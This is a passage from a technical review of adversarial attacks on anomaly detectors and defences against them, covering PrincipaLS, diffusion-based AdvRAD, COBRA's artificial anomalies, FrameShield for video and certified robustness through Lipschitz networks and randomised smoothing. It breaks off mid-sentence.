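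Goodge and colleagues tested APAE only on perturbed anomalies. Under the two-sided attack by Lo and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.104 on MNIST and 0.058 on MVTec AD. Cao and colleagues measured 0.299 on MVTec AD with the same budget of 2/255, which is also well below chance. The gap between the two MVTec AD results may arise because gradients are hard to compute through APAE's search, but Cao and colleagues also tried an attack designed for such cases and it was no more effective. They used larger images too, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

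#### Discarding most of the code

Lo and colleagues argue that a detector can discard more information than a classifier can. PrincipaLS (principal latent space), the defence they proposed alongside their comparison, applies this idea by discarding most of the encoder's output and, with it, much of the perturbation.

For a 32 × 32 image, the encoder outputs a grid of 16 positions with hundreds of numbers at each. PrincipaLS compresses this output Z with two rounds of PCA:

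$$a = (Z-\mu_V)\,u, \qquad c = U_S^{\top}(a-\mu_S)$$

The first round replaces the numbers at each position with a single number, their component along one learned direction u. This leaves a list of 16 numbers, a. The second round describes that list as a combination of eight learned patterns, the columns of U_S, so only the eight numbers in c remain. (μ_V and μ_S are learned averages.) PrincipaLS then reverses both rounds and passes the result to the decoder.

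The direction and the patterns are fixed after training, so an attacker can influence the reconstruction only through those eight numbers. Whatever the input, the decoder tends to produce something like a normal image, so perturbed anomalies still have a large reconstruction error.

PrincipaLS, which also includes adversarial training, raised AUROC under PGD on MNIST from 0.357 with adversarial training alone to 0.706. Without the second round of PCA it reached 0.566, so the first round accounted for more than half of the gain. PrincipaLS did better against both kinds of attack, scoring 0.905 when the attacker perturbed normal digits and 0.881 when they perturbed anomalies, but the undefended detector scored higher against perturbed anomalies, at 0.939.

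Further tests support the idea that detectors can tolerate losing information. When the first round kept 64 directions instead of one, the detector's AUROC under attack on MNIST fell from 0.706 to 0.557. A CIFAR-10 classifier showed the opposite pattern. It classified 30.6% of attacked images correctly with one direction, 48.3% with 64 directions and 51.2% with plain adversarial training.

However, too much compression can weaken detection. Keeping one pattern in the second round instead of eight reduced the AUROC under attack to 0.549. A small code also doesn't guarantee that anomalies will be rebuilt badly, since Bouman and Heskes found some that an autoencoder rebuilt almost perfectly from two numbers.

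Lo and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks. One was designed to minimise how much the two rounds of PCA change the code, and the other to move the compressed code away from its clean value. Both did less damage than ordinary PGD, apparently because the extra objective interfered with changing the anomaly score. This is mildly encouraging, but a better adaptive attack may exist.

An AUROC of 0.706 would still mean a very high error rate in practice. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly under PGD, PrincipaLS misclassified 80.3% of the other. Its AUROC under attack was much lower outside MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, at 0.246 on CIFAR-10 and 0.243 on MVTec AD.

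When Mirzaei and colleagues retested PrincipaLS on MVTec AD in 2025, with the same budget of 2/255, they obtained almost the same averages as the original test: 63.6% on clean images and 24.4% under attack. The results for individual products differed much more. The attacked score for wood fell from 52.4% in the original test to 31.2% in the retest, while the score for leather rose from 8.0% to 26.5%. Cao and colleagues found lower averages, 46.4% on clean images and 16.0% under attack. In all three tests, PrincipaLS failed to protect industrial inspection from this attack.

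### When cleaning the input removes the defect

A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove random noise. DiffPure, a defence for classifiers, uses one to clean the input before classification. It adds enough noise to drown out the adversarial perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes both together. If this turns a perturbed image of a panda back into an ordinary one, the classifier can label it correctly.

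The method can backfire in front of an anomaly detector. A diffusion model that has learned what normal leather looks like may treat a coloured stain as something else to clean away. The detector then receives a picture of good leather and raises no alarm. Cao and colleagues measured this on MVTec AD by placing DiffPure in front of CFA and varying the amount of noise, up to a maximum of 1,000 steps:

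| Steps of noise | AUROC without an attack | AUROC under attack |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None (CFA alone) | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 22.7% |
| 25 | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.2% |
| 200 | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| 300 | 63.0% | 49.6% |

A little noise leaves most of the perturbation intact, but adding more removes the defects along with the perturbation and steadily lowers the score on clean images. No setting did much better than chance under attack.

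Cao and colleagues' solution, AdvRAD, uses the difference between the input and the cleaned image as the anomaly score, instead of passing the cleaned image to another detector. Removing the defect therefore reveals it. Suppose a stain is 60 brightness steps darker than the leather around it, and the diffusion model restores the leather's normal colour. The stain then produces a difference of 60. An attacker who can change each pixel by only 2 steps can't reduce that difference below 58, unless the perturbation also stops the model from removing the stain.

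AdvRAD adds noise once and removes it in one step. Let ξ be random noise, ᾱ the share of the original image's variance that remains (in practice after 100 of the 1,000 steps), and n_θ the network's estimate of the noise. The noisy image and the cleaned image are

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\xi, \qquad \tilde{x} = \frac{x_k - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;n_\theta(x_k)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}$$

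Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\tilde{x} - x = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha}{\bar\alpha}}\,\bigl(\xi - n_\theta(x_k)\bigr)$$

The reconstruction error is therefore proportional to the network's error in estimating the noise. On normal leather, the network separates the noise from the surface. On a stain, it treats part of the defect as noise, which raises the anomaly score. AdvRAD measures the reconstruction error at four image scales and compares it with the errors on normal training images.

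On MVTec AD, AdvRAD's AUROC was 93.9% without an attack and 81.1% under PGD at 2/255. The five undefended detectors in the same test averaged between 0% and 2.3% under attack. But AdvRAD's results varied widely between products. Its AUROC fell from 94.4% to 39.0% on pills and from 79.2% to 38.9% on cables.

Using a diffusion model doesn't by itself make a detector robust to attack. AnoDDPM, an earlier detector designed for medical images, also adds noise and measures the reconstruction error, but it uses simplex noise, which has a smoother spatial pattern. Even with AdvRAD's scoring method and one-step cleaning, AnoDDPM's AUROC under attack on MVTec AD was only 23.1%.

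AdvRAD's random noise also makes it harder to attack, because the gradient changes every time the detector runs. An attacker can compensate by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Cao and colleagues tried this with 20 draws on VisA, and the average AUROC fell to 73.9%, from 81.3% under ordinary PGD. The score fell from 72.4% to 51.2% on cashews and from 63.3% to 46.2% on candles, though they describe the effect as small. More draws might lower the scores further. Another attack, which approximates the gradient, left AUROC on MVTec AD at 88.3%. This is higher than under PGD, so the attack was weaker and the result adds little evidence of robustness.

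### A second detector to watch the first

A defender can also leave the original detector unchanged and add another that looks for signs of evasion. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes two such detectors, built to counter an attack called PANDA.

PANDA turns 235 network packets into an image with one row per packet and 235 columns of bits. The first 32 columns record the time since the previous packet. The attack changes only these columns, so the addresses, ports and packet lengths stay intact.

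The first of the new detectors checks where the original autoencoder makes its reconstruction errors. It divides the error in the timing columns by the error in the whole image:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{\text{timing columns}} |x-\hat{x}|}{\sum_{\text{all columns}} |x-\hat{x}|}$$

Here x̂ is the reconstruction. An attack that changes only the timing should concentrate the errors there, so the detector raises an alarm when S is at least 0.160. On traffic from network cameras, S averaged about 0.037 without the attack and 0.32 with it.

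The other new detector is a small autoencoder that examines only the timing bits. It learns what normal timing looks like and flags sequences that it reconstructs poorly.

Both did extremely well overall, but the first had a serious weakness. It missed 111 of 39,058 perturbed images and wrongly flagged 2 of 39,058 unperturbed ones. The second missed 19 of 1,342 perturbed sequences and wrongly flagged 1 of 1,342 unperturbed ones. However, the first detector caught only 28% of the perturbed images when the attacker scanned a smart light bulb for open ports, and 24% when the attacker scanned it for available services. These two cases barely affected the total because, with just 111 misses overall, they can have included no more than about 150 images.

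The tests also didn't show that the attack works on real traffic. Saving the perturbed images as network packets requires rounding the timestamps to whole microseconds and keeping them in order, which largely undid the evasion. The first new detector was tested on images before this conversion, and the second on packets that the original detector might have caught anyway.

The images may not even have evaded the original detector. Evasion requires a lower reconstruction error, but the attack formula in the paper increases the error, and Bunzel and Siwakoti chose the perturbation size at which it peaked. They may only have confused the signs when writing the formula, because the paper defines its score as the negative of the error. If not, the perturbed traffic would have been easier for the original detector to flag.

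Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker didn't know about the new detectors, and left adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who did know could change other parts of the packets as well as the timing. If the errors were spread evenly across the image, the timing columns would contain 32/235 of them, or 13.6%, which is below the alarm threshold of 16%. The attacker would still have to keep the total error low enough to pass the original detector, and the timing normal enough to pass the small autoencoder. But the small autoencoder also relies on reconstruction error, so the attacker could try the same gradient methods on it that work on the original detector.

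## Can training on artificial anomalies make a detector robust?

Adversarial training on normal data prepares a detector for induced false alarms but not for evasion, because the developer has no anomalies to perturb. To fill this gap, a developer can create artificial anomalies, also called pseudo-anomalies, and train the detector to keep their scores high when they are perturbed. In practice, developers use a classification or contrastive loss for this instead of the raw score, since a network could otherwise reduce its loss without limit by inflating those scores. The method's weakness is that an attacker will perturb a real anomaly, while the detector has trained only on artificial ones.

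### From stock photographs to damaged products

Researchers first tried this in OOD detection by combining adversarial training with outlier exposure. Mirzaei and colleagues cite ALOE (2020), ATOM (2021) and ATD (2022) as examples. ALOE perturbs both the normal training images and an auxiliary set of outliers. ATOM selects the auxiliary outliers that are hardest for the model to distinguish from normal data, and ATD uses a second network to generate outliers.

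Mirzaei and colleagues point out that someone has to remove any normal examples from auxiliary data, and that the data may bias the detector towards the particular anomalies it contains. In medicine, suitable data may also be scarce.

*RODEO* (2025) instead generates outliers to suit the normal data. It finds words close in meaning to the normal class's label, then uses those words and the normal training images to generate images that resemble the normal ones but don't belong with them. Its AUROC under attack was up to 50% higher than that of earlier methods. The method needs a label that describes the normal data, which is easy to provide for a screw in a factory but may be hard to provide for a mixed stream of images.

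COBRA, by Mirzaei and colleagues, needs only the normal images. It applies at least two distortions to them, chosen at random and in random order. For example, it may cut a photograph of a hazelnut into quarters and shuffle them, then move a square patch elsewhere in the image. Other distortions blur the image, add noise or blend it with a second image. The distorted images keep much of the original's lighting and texture, so the network can't use those to tell them from normal images.

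Some distorted images still look normal. A good screw turned by 30 degrees is still a good screw, and training the detector to flag it would cause false alarms. COBRA therefore filters the images with a likelihood test:

1. It trains a classifier to recognise which distortion an image has undergone, and uses the classifier's internal features to describe images.
2. It fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the features of the normal training images and calculates how likely each image is under this model.
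3. It keeps a distorted image only if its likelihood is in the range of the lowest 5% of normal images. Otherwise, it starts again with new distortions.

Without this filter, COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 89.1% to 76.0% on clean images and from 75.1% to 68.2% under attack. The exact cutoff mattered little, since any value between 2% and 20% gave an AUROC under attack between 73.9% and 75.1%.

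### Pushing good and damaged images apart

COBRA trains its network with a contrastive loss, which teaches the network to give similar features to images that belong together and different features to images that don't. The ordinary version starts by making two slightly altered views of each image, x₁ and x₂, for example by changing the colours or cropping the edges. It then minimises

$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_1),\,f(x_2))/t}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_1),\,f(x_k))/t}}$$

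Here f gives the features of an image, sim is the cosine similarity between two sets of features, and t is a constant that controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator covers x₂ and the views of every other image in the training batch. The loss falls when x₁ becomes more similar to x₂ and less similar to the views of other images.

The ordinary loss pushes apart even two normal images in the same batch, such as two good hazelnuts, although a detector needs to treat both as normal. Mirzaei and colleagues call these "spurious negative pairs" and argue that they also misdirect the perturbations in adversarial training, which should push normal images and anomalies towards each other.

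COBRA's loss singles out the pair that certainly belongs apart, an image x and its own distorted version Υ(x):

$$L_{\text{COBRA}} = -\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_1),\,f(x_2))/t} - e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_1),\,f(\Upsilon(x)))/t}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_1),\,f(x_k))/t}}$$

The full loss sums these terms over both views of every image in the batch. When x is a distorted image, Υ(x) is the normal image it was made from.

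Suppose the exponential is 8 for the other view of a good hazelnut, 4 for its distorted version and 4 for a different good hazelnut. The ordinary loss is −ln(8/16), or 0.69. Halving either of the 4s reduces it by 0.13, so pushing away the second good hazelnut lowers the loss as much as pushing away the distorted version. COBRA's loss is −ln((8 − 4)/16), or 1.39. Halving the exponential for the distorted version now reduces the loss by 0.54, while halving the one for the second good hazelnut still reduces it by 0.13.

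Under the new loss, the network therefore still pushes normal images apart, but it pushes each image much harder away from its distorted version. In the formula as printed, the logarithm is also undefined whenever an image is more similar to its distorted version than to its other view, because the numerator is then negative.

COBRA adds an ordinary classification loss, which separates normal images from distorted ones. For adversarial training, it uses ten steps of PGD to search for the perturbation that most increases the combined loss. It then treats the perturbed image as another view of the original. A perturbed image of a good hazelnut has to stay close to the original, and a perturbed image of a damaged one has to stay far from its undamaged source.

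Mirzaei and colleagues compared several losses on MVTec AD, using the same artificial anomalies for each. Under attack, the ordinary contrastive loss gave an AUROC of 58.7%. COBRA's contrastive loss gave 68.2%, and adding the classification loss raised this to 75.1%. Supervised contrastive learning, which treats all images in the same group as belonging together, should largely solve the problem of spurious pairs, but it reached only 60.5%. The extra push between opposite pairs therefore seems to explain more of COBRA's improvement than any reduction in the push between normal images.

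Robustness depends on the training method as well as the anomalies. In their PatchGuard paper, Nafez and colleagues adversarially trained four detectors that already used artificial anomalies (DRÆM, NSA, CutPaste and GLASS), and all four still performed poorly under attack.

### What COBRA gains and what it costs

The table gives AUROC on MVTec AD, with attacks using 1,000 steps of PGD at ε = 2/255. It includes ZARND, an earlier robust method that compares images using features from an adversarially trained network and doesn't use artificial anomalies.

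| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| COBRA | 89.1% | 75.1% |
| COBRA without adversarial training | 95.2% | 5.8% |
| COBRA without artificial anomalies | 57.6% | 10.8% |
| ZARND | 71.6% | 30.1% |

Training on artificial anomalies without adversarial training produces a detector that works well on clean images but fails under attack. Adversarial training without artificial anomalies produces one that barely works even on clean images, though this result is harder to interpret because removing the anomalies also changed the loss. Unexplained errors in COBRA's published scores make all of these figures less certain.

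With its threshold set to catch 95% of defects, COBRA flags 18.5% of good parts when there is no attack. Under attack, it has to flag 36.8% of good parts to catch the same share of defects. This is a large improvement over ZARND's 69.2%, but few factories could re-examine more than a third of their good parts.

On MVTec AD, the protection also weakens quickly as the budget grows. COBRA's AUROC under attack is 56.1% at 4/255 and 34.2% at 8/255, the conventional budget for images. On Fashion-MNIST, its AUROC hardly changes and is still 89.1% at 8/255.

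Mirzaei and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered COBRA's average AUROC on clean images across their datasets from 90.7% to 84.1%. It also increased training time from 9 hours to 95 on MVTec AD, and from 70 hours to 500 on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Once trained, the detector scores an image in about 4 milliseconds, similar to the undefended detectors in the comparison.

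### Artificial anomalies that move

*FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to surveillance video. The training data include real anomalies, such as fights and road accidents, which makes the task easier in one respect than training on normal data alone. However, each label covers a whole video, so the developer knows that a video contains an accident but not when it happens.

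Adversarial training on whole videos works poorly. These detectors usually divide a video into short chunks and use the highest chunk score as the video's score. Suppose four chunks score 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The gradient passes only through the chunk that scored 0.9, so the attack used in training perturbs only that chunk, but an attacker can perturb all four at test time. On the ShanghaiTech street videos, adversarial training on whole-video scores gave an AUROC of only 37.1% under attack.

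FrameShield therefore needs a label for every chunk. It first trains an ordinary detector and uses it to estimate which chunks of the anomalous videos are anomalous. These estimates contain many errors, so the method adds artificial anomalies whose exact timing is known. It picks out a prominent object in a normal video, distorts the area around it, and moves the distorted area along a curved path over the following frames. It then does adversarial training on all the labelled chunks.

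The test used the signed attack on individual frames, with 1,000 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.5/255. The table gives AUROC for individual frames, first across all the test videos and then within the anomalous videos alone:

| Dataset | All videos: no attack | All videos: attacked | Anomalous videos: no attack | Anomalous videos: attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UCSD Ped2 | 97.1% | 81.3% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
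| ShanghaiTech | 89.5% | 87.1% | 62.3% | 61.9% |
| UCF-Crime | 80.2% | 78.7% | 60.1% | 53.4% |
| MSAD | 78.9% | 76.2% | 64.4% | 60.2% |
| TAD | 85.1% | 77.2% | 50.9% | 30.0% |

Seven undefended detectors scored at most 12.1% under the same attack across all videos, so FrameShield's gain is very large. Its scores within anomalous videos are much less impressive. On the TAD traffic videos, it could hardly distinguish the accident from the ordinary traffic before and after it, even without an attack. The undefended detectors also struggled to make this kind of distinction on most of the datasets. FrameShield seems to have learned more about which videos contain an anomaly than about when it occurs.

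The budget of 0.5/255 is also smaller than any change an attacker could make to a stored value in an ordinary 8-bit video file, which records brightness in steps of 1/255. Nafez and colleagues didn't test FrameShield against per-pixel changes as large as 1/255. They chose the smaller budget because training became unstable at higher ones. In an experiment on ShanghaiTech with correct labels for every frame, training at 0.5/255 gave a clean AUROC of 95.4%, while training at 1/255 gave 68.1%.

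Stronger attacks reduced detection performance somewhat more than PGD within the same budget. On UCF-Crime, the AUROC across all videos was 78.7% under PGD, 72.1% under an adapted version of AutoAttack and 71.5% under another attack. Two black-box attacks had less effect than PGD. None of these tests measured evasion separately at a fixed threshold.

### Other uses of adversarial examples in training

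Two recent methods look similar but don't train a detector to recognise perturbed anomalies.

ROAST, a healthcare method by Elnawawy and colleagues, trains a detector to catch false readings before they mislead a model that predicts, for example, a patient's blood glucose. The unlabelled false readings in its training data widen the region that the detector accepts as normal, whereas COBRA's artificial anomalies teach a detector what to reject.

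The attacks included a black-box search and three gradient methods, one of which was PGD. The gradient sign attack could change a glucose reading by up to 20 mg/dL, and the black-box attacker had to keep false readings within a plausible range.

Elnawawy and colleagues also trained detectors on all patients' data with the false readings added. ROAST, which uses only the patients who are less vulnerable to attack, had higher recall than these detectors under the black-box attack, so the choice of patients contributed to its gain in recall over ordinary training. But under PGD, ROAST's average recall was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 from training on all patients. Under the gradient sign attack, precision fell from 0.60 with ordinary training to 0.39 with ROAST for one detector, which compares each input with its nearest neighbours.

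The recall figures are a poor guide to how the detectors would perform in a hospital. Elnawawy and colleagues configured four of their five detectors to treat about half of the training data as anomalous. This suits ROAST, because half of its training examples are false readings, but a detector trained only on normal data would flag roughly half of normal inputs. A hospital would need a far lower false-alarm rate, and reducing it would probably lower recall too.

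All the attacks targeted the prediction model without accounting for the detector. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who tried to both mislead the model and keep the anomaly score low could reduce recall. They left testing such an attack to future work, so ROAST's results don't show whether its detectors resist evasion by an attacker who knows about them.

**ARTA.** Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, train a time-series detector on normal data alone. A second network, the generator, looks for short stretches of a recording that would raise the anomaly score most if each sensor's average value replaced the data there. If X is the recording, B holds the averages and the mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for each time step, the altered recording is

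$$\tilde{X} = M \odot X + (1-M)\odot B$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With A(X) as the anomaly score, the generator and the detector minimise, respectively,

$$-A(\tilde{X}) + \lambda\lVert M\rVert_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(X) + \gamma A(\tilde{X})$$

The generator tries to cause a false alarm, and the detector learns to keep its score low. This does not train the detector to keep its score high on a disguised anomaly.

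The term λ‖M‖₁ is meant to limit how much of the recording the generator can alter, but as printed it does the opposite. The data stay unchanged where M is 1, so the penalty pushes M towards 0 and more of the recording is replaced. The code may define the mask the other way round.

The training improved ordinary detection. Hojjati and Armanfard measured this with VUS-PR, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and tolerates small timing errors. Averaged over ten datasets, VUS-PR was 0.23 without the generator and 0.40 with it. The detector's performance also declined more slowly than that of three other detectors when the researchers added noise, including noise that replaced 1% to 20% of the values with extremes.

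However, Hojjati and Armanfard didn't run a gradient-based attack, which is a much stronger test than random noise. They therefore set no perturbation budget of the usual kind, and they didn't test evasion. They do prove that if a mask keeps little of a recording, a small disturbance can change the masked recording's score only slightly. But the deployed detector examines the whole recording, for which this bound is much weaker.

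### Does the protection carry over to real anomalies?

The strongest reason to doubt training on artificial anomalies is that a detector may learn to resist perturbations only of the shuffled and patched images in its training objective. A real defect such as a scratch produces different features, so a small perturbation may change its anomaly score sharply even if the same perturbation barely changes the score of any artificial anomaly.

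COBRA's results show that at least some of the protection carries over to real defects. MVTec AD's test set contains real defects that COBRA never saw in training, and COBRA's average AUROC under attack was still 75.1%. But the attack perturbed both good and defective images, so part of that score may come from resisting false alarms on good images, which a detector can learn to do without training on any anomalies.

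A better clue comes from changing the artificial anomalies while keeping the rest of COBRA the same. The table gives AUROC under attack on MVTec AD and on ImageNet-30, where one of 30 classes of everyday photographs is normal at a time:

| Artificial anomalies | MVTec AD | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10.8% | 32.5% |
| Rotated images | 12.9% | 58.2% |
| Images with a patch moved | 70.8% | 43.4% |
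| Images from a large image generator (Dream-OOD) | 36.4% | 64.1% |
| COBRA's mixture | 75.1% | 57.0% |

The best type of artificial anomaly for one dataset can be a poor choice for the other. Moving a patch leaves a local fault in an otherwise normal picture, much like a real defect, and it works well on factory images. It helps much less on ImageNet-30, where an anomaly is a different kind of object. Rotation works well on everyday photographs but gives factory images almost no protection.

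Another possible reason rotation failed on MVTec AD is that the method has no filter, so it can label a good but rotated part as an anomaly. Either way, a developer can't assume that every kind of artificial anomaly will work.

Artificial anomalies seem to work better when they are close to the normal data. Mirzaei and colleagues measured closeness with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. On MVTec AD, the FID was 129 for COBRA's anomalies and 163, 227 and 245 for those from three image generators. AUROC under attack fell as FID rose, from 75.1% with COBRA to 38.7%, 36.4% and 25.3% with the generators. Four methods are too few to establish a rule, and the order didn't hold exactly on the other datasets.

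FrameShield's experiments also suggest that more realistic artificial anomalies make a detector more robust. When the distorted area stayed in one place instead of moving through the scene, AUROC within ShanghaiTech's anomalous videos fell from 61.9% to 28.8% under attack but only from 62.3% to 60.2% without an attack, so testing on clean data alone would have largely missed the problem.

Real anomalies with imprecise labels were less useful for training than artificial ones with exact labels. On UCF-Crime, FrameShield's AUROC under attack within anomalous videos was 15.4% when it trained on real anomalies with estimated labels, 39.4% when it trained on artificial anomalies instead, and 53.4% when it trained on both. The three options ranked in the same order on TAD and MSAD. So artificial anomalies can be worth adding to real ones, but they aren't a replacement for them.

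#### Where the method fails

COBRA's average on MVTec AD combines very different scores for individual products. Under attack, it scored 99.5% on grids and 92.5% on zippers, but only 36.4% on screws. Its score on screws was 74.2% without an attack, and the drop of about 38 points was the largest for any product.

Screw defects such as a damaged thread can be very small, while the patch that COBRA moves is at least a tenth as wide as the image. The artificial anomalies may be too large to prepare the network for such defects. But size can't be the whole explanation, because leather can have small punctures and COBRA scored 91.7% on leather under attack. Nobody has tested whether smaller distortions would help with screws.

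COBRA could barely recognise defects in pills even without an attack, scoring 57.7%, so its small drop to 53.2% under attack does not show robustness. PatchCore, which has no defence, scored 96.6% on the clean pill images.

COBRA can also miss anomalies that look nothing like a distorted normal image. In one test, the normal images were colour photographs from CIFAR-100 and the anomalies were grey pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. COBRA's AUROC was only 58.2% without an attack and 32.9% under attack at 4/255. ZARND, which doesn't train on artificial anomalies, scored 97.3% and 76.3%. When the normal images came from CIFAR-10, COBRA did better under attack than ZARND, at 75.7% compared with 67.3%, so the failure depends on the normal data as well as on the anomalies.

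Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA works better on texture defects than on anomalies that differ in meaning, such as a different kind of object. On ImageNet-30, its AUROC under attack ranged from 16.4% to 96.7%, depending on which class was treated as normal.

Most of this evidence comes from closely connected teams. Mohammad Hossein Rohban is an author of COBRA, PatchGuard, FrameShield, RODEO and ZARND, so agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

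A more direct test would perturb only real anomalies and report the miss rate. A manufacturer with even 20 real defects might learn more by saving them for this test than by training on them. A developer with no real anomalies could leave one type of distortion out of training, use it to make test anomalies and perturb those. If the detector flags these anomalies before they are perturbed but misses them afterwards, it has learned to recognise an unfamiliar type of anomaly but is not robust to attacks on it.

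## Can a detector's robustness be guaranteed?

A detector that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no sufficiently small change to a given input can alter the detector's decision on it, whether the attack is known or new. The largest distance r that the proof covers is the certified radius.

Attacks give an upper bound on a detector's worst-case AUROC, and certificates give a lower bound. If a detector's AUROC is 60% under attack and its certified AUROC is 40%, the worst case is between 40% and 60%. A wide gap means that the attack is weak, the proof is loose, or both.

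An operator can also use a certificate on an input that may already have been tampered with. Suppose a reading raises no alarm and has a certified radius of 0.2. If an attacker changed it by less than 0.2, the original reading would have raised no alarm either, so the tampering didn't affect the decision.

### Scores that change slowly

The simplest certificates limit how fast the anomaly score can change. A score is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

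$$|s(x+\delta) - s(x)| \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

for every input x and every change δ. Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel or reading. If L = 1, the score is called 1-Lipschitz, and the inequality becomes

$$s(x) - \lVert\delta\rVert \;\le\; s(x+\delta) \;\le\; s(x) + \lVert\delta\rVert$$

Suppose the threshold τ is 1.0 and an anomaly scores 1.5. The left-hand inequality shows that no change smaller than 0.5 can hide the anomaly. If a normal input scores 0.8, the right-hand inequality shows that no change smaller than 0.2 can make it raise an alarm. One property therefore protects against both evasion and induced false alarms, and the certified radius is

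$$r = \frac{|s(x)-\tau|}{L}$$

*EcoDefender* (2025), a detector for network traffic, uses the evasion half of this result. An attacker with budget ε cannot suppress an alarm if its score exceeds the threshold by more than Lε.

The guarantee is useful only if L is known and small compared with the gap between the score and the threshold. Multiplying every score and the threshold by ten makes both the gap and L ten times larger, so the radius stays the same.

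*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* calls its detector provably robust because the detector's score is Lipschitz continuous. The detector trains a network f to output −x for a normal input x and uses ‖f(x) + x‖ as the score. If f has a Lipschitz constant of L_f, the score has a constant of at most L_f + 1 by the triangle inequality. But any ordinary ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the proof offers protection only when L_f is small. Hojjati and Armanfard assume that a finite Lipschitz constant exists for their time-series detector, and acknowledge that their analysis doesn't guarantee global robustness.

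### A network that measures distance

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) presents OCSDF, a detector whose Lipschitz constant is known to be at most 1. OCSDF aims to score each input by its signed distance from the edge of the normal region, positive outside and negative inside (the paper uses the opposite signs). Moving an input by 0.1 can't change this distance by more than 0.1, so the signed distance is 1-Lipschitz.

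The edge of the normal data is unknown, so OCSDF learns it by training a classifier to separate normal data from artificial points. These points start spread evenly over the input space. The method then repeatedly moves them towards the classifier's current estimate of the edge and trains the classifier again.

The network's layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and an activation function that only sorts values. No layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best network of this kind recovers the true distance, up to a small constant, if the artificial points fill the space outside the normal region. The certificate doesn't depend on this result, so it holds even if training goes badly and the network learns the wrong edge.

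The same property gives a certified AUROC without running any attack. Within a radius r, an attacker can raise a normal input's score by at most r and lower an anomaly's by at most r. A pair is therefore certain to stay in the right order if its scores are more than 2r apart:

$$\text{certified AUROC}(r) = \Pr\left[\,s(x_{\text{anomalous}}) - s(x_{\text{normal}}) > 2r\,\right]$$

The table gives the average results in per cent, with one class treated as normal at a time:

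| Euclidean radius | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (no attack) | 95.5 | 57.4 |
| 8/255 | 93.2 | 53.1 |
| 16/255 | 89.9 | 48.8 |
| 36/255 | 78.4 | 38.4 |
| 72/255 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

On MNIST without an attack, OCSDF was about as accurate as Deep SVDD, which scored 94.8%. But its guarantee varied greatly between digits. At a radius of 72/255, the certified AUROC was 96.2% when the normal digit was 1 and 14.1% when it was 2.

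These radii are also smaller than they look, because they limit the total (L2) change to an image, whereas the usual budget of 8/255 applies to each pixel. A total change of 72/255, spread evenly, alters each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by only about 2.6/255 and each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 1.3/255.

OCSDF's weak results on CIFAR-10 probably come from how it measures distance. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is harmless but can change thousands of values, while a hairline crack may change only a few dozen, so the cracked image can be much closer to the original than the shifted one. When Béthune and colleagues trained OCSDF on cats and tested it on dogs, its AUROC was barely above 55%. They concluded that this kind of distance suits tabular data and simple images, but not more complex images.

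A 2025 retest by Mirzaei and colleagues supports this. On MVTec AD, OCSDF's AUROC fell from 58.7% without an attack to 7.0% under PGD. Their own detector, COBRA, which offers no guarantee, scored 75.1% under the same attack.

The 7.0% doesn't contradict OCSDF's certificate, because the attack was allowed a change more than ten times the largest radius in the table above. It could change every pixel value by 2/255, which for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels allows a total Euclidean change of about 3.0. The 58.7% is a more basic problem, because it leaves little to guarantee.

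### Adding noise and taking the median

Randomised smoothing can certify an existing network without restricting the types of layer it uses. For a classifier, it adds different random noise to many copies of an input and returns the class the network predicts most often. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the result when a large majority of the copies get the same class.

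An anomaly detector outputs a number rather than a class, so its noisy scores can't be combined by majority vote. They can be averaged instead, but Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Detection as Regression* that averaging gives a weak guarantee when scores can vary widely. They studied object detectors, which pose the same problem because they output the coordinates of boxes around objects.

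The guarantee for an average depends on the lowest and highest scores the detector could give. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the noisy copies average 1.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. After a change of size 0.25, the proof guarantees only that the average lies between about 0.4 and 4.7. If scores could reach 10,000, the range would widen to 0.2–9.2, even if every noisy copy scored close to 1.5. Reconstruction error usually has no upper limit, so the proof then gives no useful guarantee.

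Chiang and colleagues use the median instead, which a few extreme scores barely affect. Let h_p(x) be the p-th percentile of the noisy scores, with p written as a fraction, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. For any change δ with a Euclidean size of at most ε,

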